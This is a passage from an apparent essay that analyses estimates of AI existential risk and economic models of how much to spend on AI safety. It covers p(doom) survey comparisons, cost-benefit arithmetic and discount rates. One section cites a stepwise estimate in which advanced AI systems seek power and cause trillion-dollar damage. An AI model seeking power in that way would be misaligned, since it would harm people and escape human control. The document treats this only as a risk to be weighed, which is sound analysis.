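Hubinger's 10% looks twice as high as the 5% that AI researchers gave for the next 100 years. To compare them properly, one has to put both on the same period. If the risk is the same every year, a probability P over T years becomes, over ten years,

1 − (1 − P)^(10/T)

With P at 5% and T at 100, this gives 0.5% per decade. The 2022 experts' 3% chance of extinction by 2100, about 78 years, becomes 0.4% per decade. Hubinger's figure is at least twenty times higher than either. A 10% risk in every decade would compound to 65% over a century.

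These figures depend heavily on the assumption of a constant yearly risk, which the 2022 experts did not share. At a constant rate, their 3% by 2100 would imply about 0.3% by 2030, but they gave 0.02%. Their later figures imply about 0.5% a decade between 2030 and 2050 and 0.4% a decade after that. If instead half of the AI researchers' 5% fell within the next ten years, their ten-year figure would be 2.5%. People who expect powerful AI very soon have reason to put most of the century's risk in its early years, which would close some of the gap with Hubinger. They should then also expect the risk to fall afterwards, if humanity survives.

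Differences in the outcome being forecast can distort a comparison even more. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts saw at least a 10% chance of "catastrophic harm" within five years from 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. The study's examples of catastrophic harm are more than a million deaths (a million is about 1 person in 8,000) or a loss of more than $100 billion, so the result is less alarming relative to Hubinger's figure than it sounds. In the 2026 panel, estimated probabilities fell steeply as the size of the disaster grew. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, compared with 1% to 5% for one that killed a tenth of humanity.

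### Building the number from steps

Some people break the forecast into a chain of smaller estimates instead of making a single guess. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, whose figures Hadshar quotes, estimated a 65% chance that it would become feasible by 2070 to build AI able to plan and act strategically. If it did, he saw an 80% chance of strong incentives to build it. He then estimated a 40% chance that safe systems would be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive, and a 65% chance that some systems would then seek power in ways that did more than a trillion dollars of damage. Multiplying these gives about 14%, and including a further step to permanent catastrophe lowered his estimate to 5%.

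A critic can now say which step is wrong, which is a real improvement on a bare percentage, but the total is no more reliable. Hardly anyone can judge such probabilities precisely enough to tell 55% from 65%, yet adding ten percentage points to each of the four estimates would raise the total from 14% to 25%, and subtracting ten points from each would lower it to 6%.

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen and two co-authors, 2026) starts from the ways humanity might survive. Technical barriers may prevent extremely powerful AI, or governments may ban research into it. Failing that, powerful AI may have goals that leave people alone, or people may reliably detect and disable the systems that don't. Humanity is destroyed only if all four protections fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing, regardless of whether the others fail, the probability of doom is 0.5⁴, or about 6%.

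Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, objects that the layers of protection are related, so someone who has no idea about any of them should arrive at a higher probability of doom than it first seems. In an extreme case, a single cause, such as a reckless race between countries, would defeat either all four layers or none. If each layer still has an even chance of failing, the probability of doom is 50%, compared with about 6% if the layers were independent.

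### Too unreliable to use?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, argue that governments should not use these numbers at all. The odds of a car crash can be estimated from past crashes, and the odds of an asteroid strike from well-tested physics, but a percentage for extinction by AI rests only on personal judgement. Forecasters can demonstrate good judgement on questions that come up often, but not on unique or very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor describe putting a percentage on such a judgement as speculation "laundered through pseudo-quantification". They point out that governments do not worry much about an alien invasion, although nobody can rule that out either.

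Much of this is right. As the calculation for ten years without a catastrophe showed, such a record is only weak evidence for a low estimate over a high one.

Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that probabilities make people accountable, because others can track who predicts AI progress well. Probabilities can also be used alongside scenarios and other planning aids. Her argument holds for forecasts of AI progress, several of which have publicly proved wrong, but it is weaker for forecasts of catastrophe, because accuracy on the 2022 questions was only weakly related to people's estimates of long-run risk.

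In November 2026 Hattiangadi and co-authors argued that the case for a high probability of AI catastrophe is spurious. If they are right, people who rely on that case should give up their high estimates. That would not show that the probability is low, just as WWF's missing report did not show how much forest the world had lost.

The usual reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that officials who refuse to estimate the risk still imply an estimate when they decide what to fund. The $34 billion programme breaks even if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. If officials believe it would remove 1% of whatever risk there is, it is worth its price when that risk is above 0.1%, and officials who turn it down are acting as though the risk is lower.

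The reply proves a little less than its supporters think. Officials might reject the programme because they doubt it would remove even 1% of the risk, or because the money would do more good elsewhere. Their refusal implies an upper limit only on the product of the risk and the share of it the programme would remove. Still, they have made a quantitative judgement, and it would be better to state it openly.

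Narayanan and Kapoor advise choosing policies that help across a wide range of possible levels of risk, including negligible ones. That is sensible for cheap measures such as better computer security, but it doesn't settle what to do about expensive measures that are worthwhile only at some levels of risk. If nobody can estimate the danger of AI, nobody can be confident that strict limits on AI would do more harm than good, either.

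### From 0.1% to 20%

A defensible range for the probability of human extinction or a comparably lasting loss of control by 2100 is about 0.1% to 20%. Both ends come from the group of 22, whom the institute picked for their disagreement. The sceptics averaged 0.12% and the worried experts 20%. The estimates of the 2022 superforecasters and experts fall between these figures, as do the medians and means from the large survey of AI researchers. Hubinger's estimate fits within the range only if at least half of the risk through the end of the century falls in the next ten years. The true probability may lie outside the range, but an estimate of zero or 99% needs much stronger evidence than professional experience in the field.

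No single figure between 0.1% and 20% can be treated as the probability of AI catastrophe. The popular 5% is a median, which doubles when the question mentions control, and the corresponding mean is roughly three times as high. Taking the middle of the range doesn't help, because the arithmetic mean of 0.1% and 20% is about 10% and the geometric mean is about 1.4%. An analyst should do the cost-benefit calculation at 0.1%, at something between 1% and 5%, and at 20%. If a proposal passes at all three, the case for it doesn't depend on who is right about p(doom), but if it passes only at 20%, the case depends on the most worried experts being right.

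## Economic models of how much to spend

Jones assumed a 1% chance that AI kills everyone within about a decade and asked what share of GDP Americans should give up to lower it. He regards 1% as conservative compared with the 5% that AI researchers gave, although their estimate is only 0.5% a decade if the risk is spread evenly over a century. His main calculation leaves out future generations, so the answer depends only on what people alive today would pay for their own survival.

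### The choice between income and safety

In the model, a typical person has an income y, pays x of it towards making AI safer and consumes the rest, c. The person chooses x to make this total as large as possible:

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Here u(c) is the well-being from consumption before the danger arrives, and δ(x) is the probability of extinction when it does. V is the value of life afterward if humanity survives, and β discounts it by 1% a year for the delay. Every dollar spent on safety is a dollar less to consume, so the person should keep spending until the well-being lost by giving up one more dollar of consumption equals the well-being gained from a better chance of survival.

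Jones describes the risk with one equation:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

In the equation, δ₀ is the baseline risk and φ is the share of it that spending can remove. N people each pay x, and α sets how fast their combined spending lowers the reducible part. The risk is δ₀ with no spending and approaches (1 − φ)δ₀ as spending grows without limit. Each additional dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining reducible risk, so it reduces risk slightly less than the dollar before.

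Since α is hard to picture, Jones sets it by asking what fraction of the reducible risk a whole year's GDP would remove. He calls this fraction ξ.

| Input | Starting value | Range in the simulations | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline risk, δ₀ | 1% | 0% to 2% | Assumed, with surveys in mind |
| Reducible share, φ | 0.5 | 0 to 1 | Assumed |
| Fraction of the reducible risk that a year's GDP removes, ξ | 0.5 | 0 to 0.99 | Assumed |
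| Value of a life | $10 million, or 180 years of average consumption | $5 million to $15 million | Measured, for small everyday risks |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 | Assumed |
| How fast extra consumption loses its value, θ | 2 | Fixed | Conventional assumption |

A θ of 2 means that when people's consumption doubles, they get a quarter as much from one more dollar.

With the starting values, Jones finds that the optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Halving the baseline risk lowers the optimum to 8.3%, and doubling it raises the optimum to 23.2%. If only a fifth of the risk is reducible, the optimum is 5.9%. More effective spending can also lower the optimum, to 12.5% at a ξ of 0.8, because less money is needed. If people also care about one future generation the size of the present one, the optimum is 29.5%.

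Jones then solved the model 10 million times, each time drawing the uncertain inputs at random from their ranges. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, and was zero in 33.1% of the runs and at least 1% of GDP in 65.1%. These percentages are shares of the sampled combinations of assumptions, so they do not mean that spending 1% of GDP has a 65% chance of being right. Someone who thought a ξ above 0.5 was implausible would draw from a different range and get different percentages.

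### Ten years of payments, one year of sacrifice

The 15.8% does not follow from the inputs. A year's GDP is about $85,000 per American. Under Jones's assumptions, spending all of it on safety would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person. The first dollars spent return a little more than the average, but still only about 42 cents each.

The recommended budget would also cost more than the benefit it would bring. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years adds up to 1.58 years of GDP, or about $134,000 a person. That is more than the $100,000 Jones would pay to remove the entire 1% risk. He values removing the half of the risk that spending can reduce at 0.6 of a year's GDP, after adjusting for age and delay. The budget would remove two-thirds of that half, for a benefit of about 0.4 of a year's GDP.

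The March 2025 draft seems to mix its units. Each period in the model lasts ten years, and the risk equation counts ten years of payments. But Jones values the life that follows at about 122 times one year's consumption, when it should be in multiples of ten years' consumption, or about 12.2. In effect, people get the safety that ten years of payments would buy but give up only one year's payments. Jones's equation gives 15.8% with the value at 122 and zero with the value at 12.2.

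With consistent units, optimal spending in the model can still be very large, but only for larger risks. If the other inputs stay the same, spending is worthwhile once the baseline risk over the decade exceeds about 2.4%. Because the missing factor is ten, Jones's results for risks of 0.5%, 1% and 2% are the correct results for risks of 5%, 10% and 20%.

| Baseline risk over the decade | Best yearly spending, Jones's units | Best yearly spending, consistent units |
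|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% of GDP | 0 |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| 5% | not given | 8.3% |
| 10% | not given | 15.8% |
| 20% | not given | 23.2% |

The correction also reverses the result of the simulations. Over the same ranges of inputs, the optimal amount to spend is zero in about 85% of runs instead of 33%. The same calculation in the original units reproduces Jones's 33%, which suggests that it follows his method. If the baseline risk can be anything up to 10%, the optimal amount is zero in about half of runs after the correction, compared with the 12.8% Jones reported.

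Later versions keep the main results. In slides from August 2025, Jones used the same starting values and reported the same average of 8%. The abstract of the published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), repeats that most scenarios justify at least 1% of GDP a year. In January 2026, Gilson still gave the average as slightly more than 8%. Correcting the units alone would have overturned these claims.

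### Two guesses about effectiveness

Lashkari (2023), an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, nearly identified the problem in slides on the draft, *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, which restated Jones's rule in dollars. (The year on the slides must be a mistake, since the draft dates from 2025.) If a life is worth $10 million, people should keep paying until one more dollar from each of them lowers the risk by only 1 in 10 million. In Jones's baseline, even the first dollar lowers it by only about 0.4 in 10 million, so the best amount to spend is zero. Lashkari did not draw that conclusion, but questioned other parts of the model.

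Besides the full model, Jones offers a shortcut for the effectiveness of spending, in which 1% more spending lowers the risk by 0.01% of its current level. Multiplying 0.01 by the 1% risk and by $10 million gives $1,000 a person. The formula calls for paying this once over the whole period. Spread over ten years, it comes to $100 a person a year, or about $34 billion a year for the United States. Jones instead reads the $1,000 as 1.8% of GDP a year, but it is 1.8% of one year's average consumption.

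With consistent units, the same 1% risk and the same value of a life, Jones's paper supports both spending nothing and spending $34 billion a year. The difference comes from two guesses about what the money would achieve. In the full model, the first billion dollars is hardly more effective than the thousandth, whereas in the shortcut it is far more effective, as one would expect if cheap and useful work is still unfunded. The correction therefore removes the argument that large spending is justified even on pessimistic assumptions about its effects, but it does not show that safety spending is wasteful.

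Lashkari also doubted that a government could fund safety without slowing AI, because most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect development. According to Lashkari's slides, total investment in AI was about 1% of US GDP, so a safety budget of 15.8% of GDP would have been about sixteen times as large. The people in Jones's model choose how much to spend once for the whole decade, whereas a real government can spend a little, learn more about the danger and change its mind.

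### The comparison with Covid

Jones compares the risk from AI to the Covid-19 pandemic. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP, mostly by working less and going out less, in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. He thinks the risk from AI is at least as large and suggests that similar spending could be worthwhile. He concedes that the pandemic was short and that nobody has shown 4% to be the right amount. He and two co-authors had earlier calculated that Americans would have paid 28% of a year's GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether.

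The comparison is attractive because the loss of GDP and the number of deaths are both measurements, but it leaves out the number of deaths that the precautions prevented. About 1.3 million Americans, or 0.4% of the population, died despite the precautions. At $10 million a life, losing 4% of GDP was worth it if the precautions lowered each person's risk of death by 0.034 percentage points, about a ninth of the 0.3%. That seems quite possible, but establishing it would require an estimate of what would have happened without the precautions, which nobody produced for London's air.

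Lashkari points out that Covid deaths were easy to identify and the cost of the response was well defined, while both the danger from AI and the nature of the investment are less clear. People who stayed at home in 2020 also protected themselves directly, whereas no one can buy personal protection from a runaway AI system. Their behavior is therefore poor evidence of how much they would pay in taxes to protect everyone.

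Lashkari suggests climate change as another parallel and puts American spending on it at 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP. That is well below the 4% lost to Covid, but it is no better a guide to how much the country ought to spend. The difference between the two figures shows how much the benchmark depends on who chooses the precedent.

### The break-even sum

The break-even risk reduction is the cost divided by the value of the lives at stake, so calculating it doesn't require a curve for the effectiveness of spending. At $10 million a life, $1 billion has to save 100 statistical lives to break even. Spread over 340 million Americans, that is a reduction of about 3 in 10 million in each person's risk of death. The 1% of GDP that Jones proposed to Gilson would cost about $3 trillion over ten years and would break even if it reduced the risk by about 0.09 percentage points. Jones ended his August 2025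 slides with a lower figure of $100 billion a year, a third of 1% of GDP, which he called straightforward to justify. That spending would break even with a reduction of about 0.03 percentage points over the decade.

An AI catastrophe would kill people everywhere, so counting only Americans is odd. The third column below values all 8.2 billion people at $10 million each. That exceeds what people in poor countries could pay, so the last column scales the value of a life in proportion to income. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's GDP, so in this narrow sense everyone alive is worth about four times as much as Americans alone.

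| Cost | Americans only | Everyone, at $10 million each | Everyone, in proportion to income |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 3 in 10 million | 1 in 100 million | 7 in 100 million |
| $1 trillion ($100 billion a year for ten years) | 0.03 points | 0.001 points | 0.007 points |
| $3 trillion (1% of US GDP for ten years) | 0.09 points | 0.004 points | 0.02 points |

Counting people in every country makes the spending look four to 24 times better, but only if Americans pay for all of it. If every country contributed 1% of its GDP, the cost would also be about four times as large, and the risk reduction needed would return to 0.09 points when lives are valued in proportion to income.

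Population and GDP are measured, and so, in a loose sense, is the value of a life. Whether a threshold is within reach depends on the baseline risk. To pay for itself on American lives alone, a programme costing 1% of US GDP would have to remove nine-tenths of the risk if the risk over the decade is 0.1%, about a tenth if it is 1%, and less than a two-hundredth if it is 20%. According to the curve in Jones's full model, the same programme would lower a 1% risk by only 0.03 percentage points, a third of the reduction needed to pay for itself.

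### A case that leaves out the distant future

*How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by the philosophers Shulman and Thornley, is the most careful attempt to justify spending with the government's own rules. They argue that governments should do much more even if people who might live later count for nothing, whereas much of the literature on human extinction appeals to the enormous number of those people. They also think that voters would never accept the sacrifices that an overriding concern for the distant future would demand, while cost-benefit analysis is already a standard tool of government.

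Their estimate covers AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, and counts any event that kills at least 5 billion people as a global catastrophe. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risk over the next century, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Together these give about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade if the risk is constant. An American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

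Shulman and Thornley propose a set of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over the decade and lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation for the United States goes as follows:

1. At least five-ninths of the world's people would die in a global catastrophe, so lowering its probability by 0.1 points lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
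3. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the benefit comes after ten years and the discount rate is 7%, it is worth $646 billion today.

The benefit-cost ratio is therefore about 1.6. About 80% of the life-years saved would belong to Americans already alive, so the benefits exceed the costs even if the next generation is not counted. Shulman and Thornley think a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that reduction, a value of $11.8 million per statistical life and a discount rate of 3%, the ratio exceeds 20.

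They are admirably strict about the official figures, using the lowest value of a life and the highest discount rate, but their support for the 0.1-point reduction is weaker. They ask the reader to imagine an enormous set of worlds that fit the present evidence, and say that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This explains what the number means but gives no reason to believe it. On their strictest assumptions, the programme fails the cost-benefit test if the reduction is below about 0.06 points, so a fairly small error in the guess would matter.

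The argument for AI spending is weaker than the total suggests. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the cost, and measures against pandemics for nearly all the rest. The pandemic measures also have independent support. Covid cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that severe have occurred about once a century, so lowering the annual chance of another from 1% to 0.8% would be worth up to $32 billion a year. This part of the case depends on an observed frequency, though the sample is only one or two pandemics.

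Nothing comparable exists for AI, and Shulman and Thornley do not say how much of the 0.1 points the AI measures would contribute. Using their strictest values, $10 billion on AI would break even if it lowered the probability of a global catastrophe by about 1.5 in 100,000. That reduction is modest, about a seven-hundredth of the AI risk they take from Ord. This supports spending $1 billion a year much more strongly than spending Jones's $310 billion.

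### What a life is worth when the risk is tiny

All these estimates depend on the value of a statistical life. According to Shulman and Thornley, American agencies rely mainly on the extra wages that people demand for dangerous jobs, while European agencies tend to ask people directly. Researchers can also look at what people pay for bicycle helmets and smoke alarms. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million. The other main federal figures were close to $12 million, but they come from the same kind of evidence, so their agreement is little evidence that the method suits extinction.

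Health economists often use much lower values. For medical treatments, American researchers frequently cite a threshold of $50,000 per additional year of healthy life. Shulman and Thornley reply that this figure dates from the mid-1990s and that inflation and growth would now take it above $100,000. At $100,000, their programme is worth $412 billion, barely more than its cost. At $50,000, it would be worth half that and would fail a cost-benefit test on their strictest assumptions, although they believe many individual measures would still pass.

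Their other adjustment works in the opposite direction, raising the value of preventing some deaths. Environmental officials in the United States and the Treasury in Britain have recommended placing a higher value on preventing deaths from cancer than deaths from accidents, because cancer is a worse way to die. Shulman and Thornley think the same applies to dying in a nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic.

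The studies behind these values typically concern risks of about 1 in 10,000 a year. A 1% risk of extinction is a hundred times larger than that, and the risk reduction needed to justify spending $1 billion is hundreds of times smaller. An earlier dispute about a particle accelerator concerned whether the value of a life stays the same this far outside the range studied.

Some people feared that collisions in an accelerator on Long Island might create a form of matter that would destroy the Earth. The American judge Richard Posner considered the danger in a 2004 book on catastrophes, and Johnson (2009) sets out his calculation in *The Black Hole Case*. Posner valued each life at $50,000, multiplied that by 6 billion people and doubled the result to allow for future lives, which gave a loss of $600 trillion. He discounted this to $500 trillion and assumed a yearly risk of 1 in 10 million for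 ten years, which made the expected loss $500 million. The accelerator cost $1.7 billion, and Posner guessed that its discoveries would be worth $2.1 billion, so the project had an expected net loss of $100 million.

Posner had a real figure for the cost of the accelerator, but he admitted that he had "plucked" the yearly benefit "out of the air". Johnson therefore chose his own arbitrary benefit, $350 million a year instead of $250 million, lowered the value of a life to $35,000, and found a gain of $1.1 billion. He seems to have forgotten Posner's doubling for future lives, which reduces the gain to about $950 million but doesn't change his point. Either the higher benefit or the lower value of a life would turn Posner's loss into a gain on its own.

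The $50,000 is the most contentious part. Studies of wages had suggested about $5 million. Posner reasoned that people demand disproportionately high compensation for a large risk, since hardly anyone would accept a 1-in-2 chance of death for money. He conjectured that they might demand almost nothing for a tiny risk. Johnson answers that a person killed by an unlikely accident is just as dead as one killed by a likely accident. He argues that neglecting tiny risks is irrational and that cost-benefit analysis should correct this.

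Johnson has the better argument where governments are concerned. Suppose a country faces a thousand separate dangers, each with a 1-in-10-million chance of killing everyone. Together they pose a 1-in-10,000 risk, the size that the wage studies cover. A government that valued a life at $50,000 when assessing each danger and at $5 million when assessing the total would refuse to pay for any of a thousand measures separately but would buy them as a package. This matters for AI because the risk reductions needed to break even are so small. At $50,000 a life, $1 billion would have to lower Americans' risk by 6 in 100,000, two hundred times the reduction needed at $10 million.

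Johnson also showed how widely the value placed on human extinction can vary. He got $3.87 septillion by counting every year of life until the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable, and zero by following American law, which generally awards nothing for a painless death that leaves no mourners. His conclusion that cost-benefit analysis sheds little light on such cases is too sweeping. Posner's result was fragile because it was a small difference between large guesses. A programme with a benefit-cost ratio of 20 would still be worth funding after most of Johnson's changes, but one with a ratio of 1.6, the programme's figure on strict assumptions, would not.

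### How much risk would be worth taking?

*The Economics of p(doom)* starts with a different decision. In an April 2026 version of the paper, Growiec and Prettner imagine a planner who wants the best for humanity and must decide whether to build AI that can do all economically valuable work. Without it, the economy grows by 1.75% a year, its historical rate. With it, growth might reach 30% a year, but the AI might also kill everyone at once with probability p. The planner should go ahead only if

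(1 − p) × (total well-being with safe AI) > (total well-being without AI)

With their preferred inputs, including a 3% discount rate, the highest acceptable p is 0.28%. (One passage gives 0.0028%, apparently because they treated the fraction 0.0028 as a percentage.) This maximum depends almost entirely on θ, the same input that Jones set at 2.

| θ | Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction |
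|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

When θ is above 1, well-being has a ceiling that no amount of consumption can exceed. Enormous wealth would add little to the well-being of people already near the ceiling, while extinction would eliminate all of it. When θ is 1 or less, there is no ceiling, and fast enough growth can outweigh almost any danger.

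Growiec and Prettner prefer a θ of 1.5 because most estimates of individuals' aversion to risk are above 1. Lashkari infers a θ of about 0.3 to 0.8 from how the value of a statistical life rises with income. At those values the planner would accept near-certain extinction for a small chance of boundless growth. Hardly anyone would agree to that, so the formula is probably a bad guide to such extreme choices whichever estimate of θ is right.

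The 0.28% figure also depends on an unrealistic assumption about consumption. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of the minimum a person needs to survive, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum, which would be plausible only if someone could live on a dollar a year. This multiple puts people so close to the ceiling that, at a θ of 1.5, the implied value of a life is about $680 million, nearly seventy times the official figure. With a minimum of $1,000 a year, the implied value falls to about $19 million and the highest acceptable risk rises from 0.28% to about 9%.

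An earlier model by Jones also gives less extreme thresholds. According to his slides, people would accept a one-time 33% risk of extinction for growth of 10% a year if θ is 1, but 2% or less if θ is 2 or 3. If AI also halved death rates by curing diseases, even people with a θ of 3 would accept a risk of about 25%. Growiec and Prettner mention this possibility but leave it out of their main calculation, which therefore counts the deaths AI might cause but not those it might prevent.

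Growiec and Prettner assume that AI development cannot be stopped and ask what people would pay to make it safe. They set θ at 1, which they consider conservative. The planner would then give up at least 10% of consumption every year forever to remove a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a 1% chance of extinction fifty years later. At a discount rate of 3% and growth of 30%, the figure is 25%.

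This is what the planner would pay for complete safety, and the model does not estimate how much safety any amount of money could buy. The planner would also be paying from an income that AI had multiplied about twentyfold within ten years, so a tenth of consumption would by then be twice everything people consume today. Growiec and Prettner base their charge of colossal underinvestment on a comparison of these sums with present spending. But a willingness to pay 10% for a perfect remedy does not justify spending 10% on the remedies that exist, just as the villagers below the dam should not pay $2 million for a repair that removes a third of the danger.

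## Discounting, future people and extreme outcomes

Raising the discount rate from 3% to 7% lowers the benefits in Shulman and Thornley's calculation by only about a third. In the dispute over climate change, a smaller difference in discount rates was enough to separate economists who wanted urgent worldwide action from those who wanted a low carbon tax that would slowly rise. The rate matters less for AI mainly because the people most worried about AI expect the danger within a decade or two, while most of the climate damage in economists' models comes a century or more from now.

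### The Ramsey formula

In 2006 the economist Nicholas Stern reviewed the economics of climate change for the British government and called for deep cuts in greenhouse gas emissions, starting almost immediately. In *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2006) argued that this conclusion came from Stern's discount rate rather than from new science or economics. When Nordhaus put Stern's assumption about future generations into his own model, the best carbon tax for 2005 rose from about $17 a ton to $159.

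Economists usually build a discount rate from a formula named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = ρ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate on money, and ρ is the yearly markdown on well-being itself, simply because it comes later. The growth rate of consumption per person is g, and η sets how fast an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. (Jones calls the same quantity θ.)

The formula follows from asking how much good a dollar will do in t years. By then consumption will have grown by a factor of (1 + g)^t, so an extra dollar will add only 1/(1 + g)^(ηt) as much well-being as it would today. Discounting later well-being by ρ a year also divides this by (1 + ρ)^t. Goulder and Williams (2012) show in *The Choice of Discount Rate for Climate Change Policy Evaluation* that, for small rates, the two divisions together are nearly equivalent to discounting at ρ + ηg. An analyst who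 cares equally about every generation can therefore still discount money heavily, because later generations will probably be richer.

The inputs below come from Goulder and Williams and from *Discounting for climate change*, a survey of the debate by the philosopher Hilary Greaves.

| | ρ | η | g | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| Nordhaus, 2007 | 3% | 1 | 1.3% | 4.3% |
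| Nordhaus, 2008 | 1% | 2 | 2% | 5% |
| Weitzman, 2007 | 2% | 2 | 2% | 6% |

Lomborg sided with Nordhaus, saying in an interview (Scientific American's *Clash*) that people's actual behaviour implied a discount rate of about 4 or 5%. In testimony to the US Senate, Lomborg (2014) used the rates from Nordhaus's model and put the damage from warming through 2200 at about 1.5% of discounted world GDP. Ecoshock's *Criticism of economic models* (2009), a page by a critic of Lomborg, gives the rate in a version of that model as 5.5%, falling to 4.5% by 2200.

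Holding both rates constant shows how much depends on the date of the loss.

| Years until the loss | Value kept at 1.4% | Value kept at 5.5% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 87% | 59% | 1.5 |
| 30 | 66% | 20% | 3.3 |
| 75 | 35% | 1.8% | 20 |
| 100 | 25% | 0.5% | about 50 |

Two economists who agreed on how much warming would occur and how much damage it would do a century from now could still differ fiftyfold over how much to pay to prevent it, because they used different discount rates. For an AI catastrophe ten years away, moving from Stern's rate to 5.5% lowers the value of prevention by only a third. That effect is small compared with the disagreement over the baseline risk, where defensible estimates run from 0.1% to 20%, a factor of 200. The discount rate matters more for anyone who expects most of the danger near the end of the century.

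### What Stern and Nordhaus disagreed about

Stern thought it indefensible to give people's well-being less weight merely because they live later. He set ρ above zero only because humanity might die out. CORE Econ's *Unit 9 Lenders and borrowers and differences in wealth* explains that his value of 0.1% stands for the yearly risk of this happening. That risk compounds to almost 10% a century. Nordhaus considered the figure only vaguely justified. Stern also took the risk as given, whereas spending on AI safety is meant to lower it.

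One argument for a ρ of zero in Greaves's survey concerns a woman, Sarah, who could live either in this century or in the next. Her life would be slightly better in the next, and nobody else's would change. A positive ρ can rank the later life as the worse outcome, even though it is better for Sarah and worse for no one. The strongest argument for a positive ρ is that impartiality between generations is too demanding. The economist Kenneth Arrow calculated that, under plausible assumptions, it would require people to save more than two-thirds of their income for later generations.

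Nordhaus also criticized what Stern's position implies. He imagined scientists finding a wrinkle in the climate that would cost 0.01% of the world's output every year from 2200 onwards. By Stern's method, it would be worth paying 15% of a year's world consumption, about $7 trillion, to remove it. Even a 10% chance of the wrinkle would justify paying about $1 trillion, and nearly as much if the damage began in 2400. The beneficiaries are expected to be far richer than those who pay. In Stern's projections, consumption per person rises from $7,600 to $94,000 by 2200, or to $81,000 with severe climate damage.

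In the most useful but less noticed result of his paper, Nordhaus kept Stern's near-zero ρ but raised η to 2.25, so that the model again matched observed interest rates and savings. The optimal carbon tax fell back to about $20 a ton. So someone can accept Stern's view that all generations matter equally and still favour Nordhaus's policy.

The two sides were also partly answering different questions. According to Goulder and Williams, the Ramsey formula with ethically chosen inputs is the right test of whether a policy raises overall well-being, while the return on investment is the right test of whether the winners could compensate the losers. Greaves similarly distinguishes choosing a project over consumption from choosing it over other investments. Lomborg was interested in the choice between investments. He argued in 2001 that many unfunded projects in poor countries offered a higher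 return than preventing climate change, so his high discount rate is partly a measure of opportunity cost.

Lomborg's argument works well for a flooded field, because a country that has invested wisely for a century can afford a sea wall or buy food abroad, but it works badly for extinction, which would leave no one to compensate. He was still fair to demand that anyone who lowers the discount rate for climate policy also lower it for malaria and AIDS, and the same requirement applies to anyone who lowers it for AI safety.

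### Very fast growth

If AI makes the economy grow much faster, the Ramsey formula gives a much higher discount rate. Growiec and Prettner consider growth of 30% a year. With η at 1 and ρ near zero, the discount rate r is then also about 30%. At that rate, losing a dollar ten years from now counts the same as losing 7 cents today, so even a catastrophe in the near future seems to count for almost nothing.

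This would be right if a life were worth a fixed number of dollars. In the Ramsey framework, however, the dollar value of a life is the well-being it holds divided by the well-being an extra dollar would bring. People who are 14 times richer, as they would be after ten years of such growth, get less from each dollar and will pay far more of them to stay alive. The two effects cancel:

value today of a life lost in t years = (well-being in that life ÷ well-being from a dollar today) × 1/(1 + ρ)^t

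Growth no longer appears in the discount factor. It can only raise the total, by making the lives at stake better. An analyst who discounts at 30% but leaves the value of a life at $10 million would count a death in ten years as a loss of about $725,000. With Stern's ρ, the consistent figure is at least $9.9 million. Bruno's memo makes the same mistake as this analyst, assuming very fast economic growth when choosing the discount rate but not when valuing a life.

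People may not behave exactly as the model assumes. If their willingness to pay for safety rose only with the square root of their income, preventing a death ten years from now would keep 27% of its value. Fast growth can also be a reason to postpone spending, since a richer society can buy safety more easily. But waiting helps only if the wealth arrives before the danger, and AI is supposed to bring both.

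### People who may never be born

A discount rate on money cannot settle whether it is bad in itself that future people never come to exist. The lecture in the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026) uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's distinction between total and person-affecting views. The total view judges outcomes by the sum of well-being, so additional happy lives make the world better. On person-affecting views, an outcome can be better only if it is better for somebody, so extinction is terrible for the people it kills but does not harm those who are never conceived.

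Longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, mostly reason from something like the total view. Shulman and Thornley summarise their best-known argument as three claims: the expected number of future people is enormous, their lives will be good on average, and a future with more good lives is better. In 2013 the philosopher Nick Bostrom supposed that a billion people could live on Earth at any time for another billion years, or about 10^16 lives in total. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth as much as saving 100 million people.

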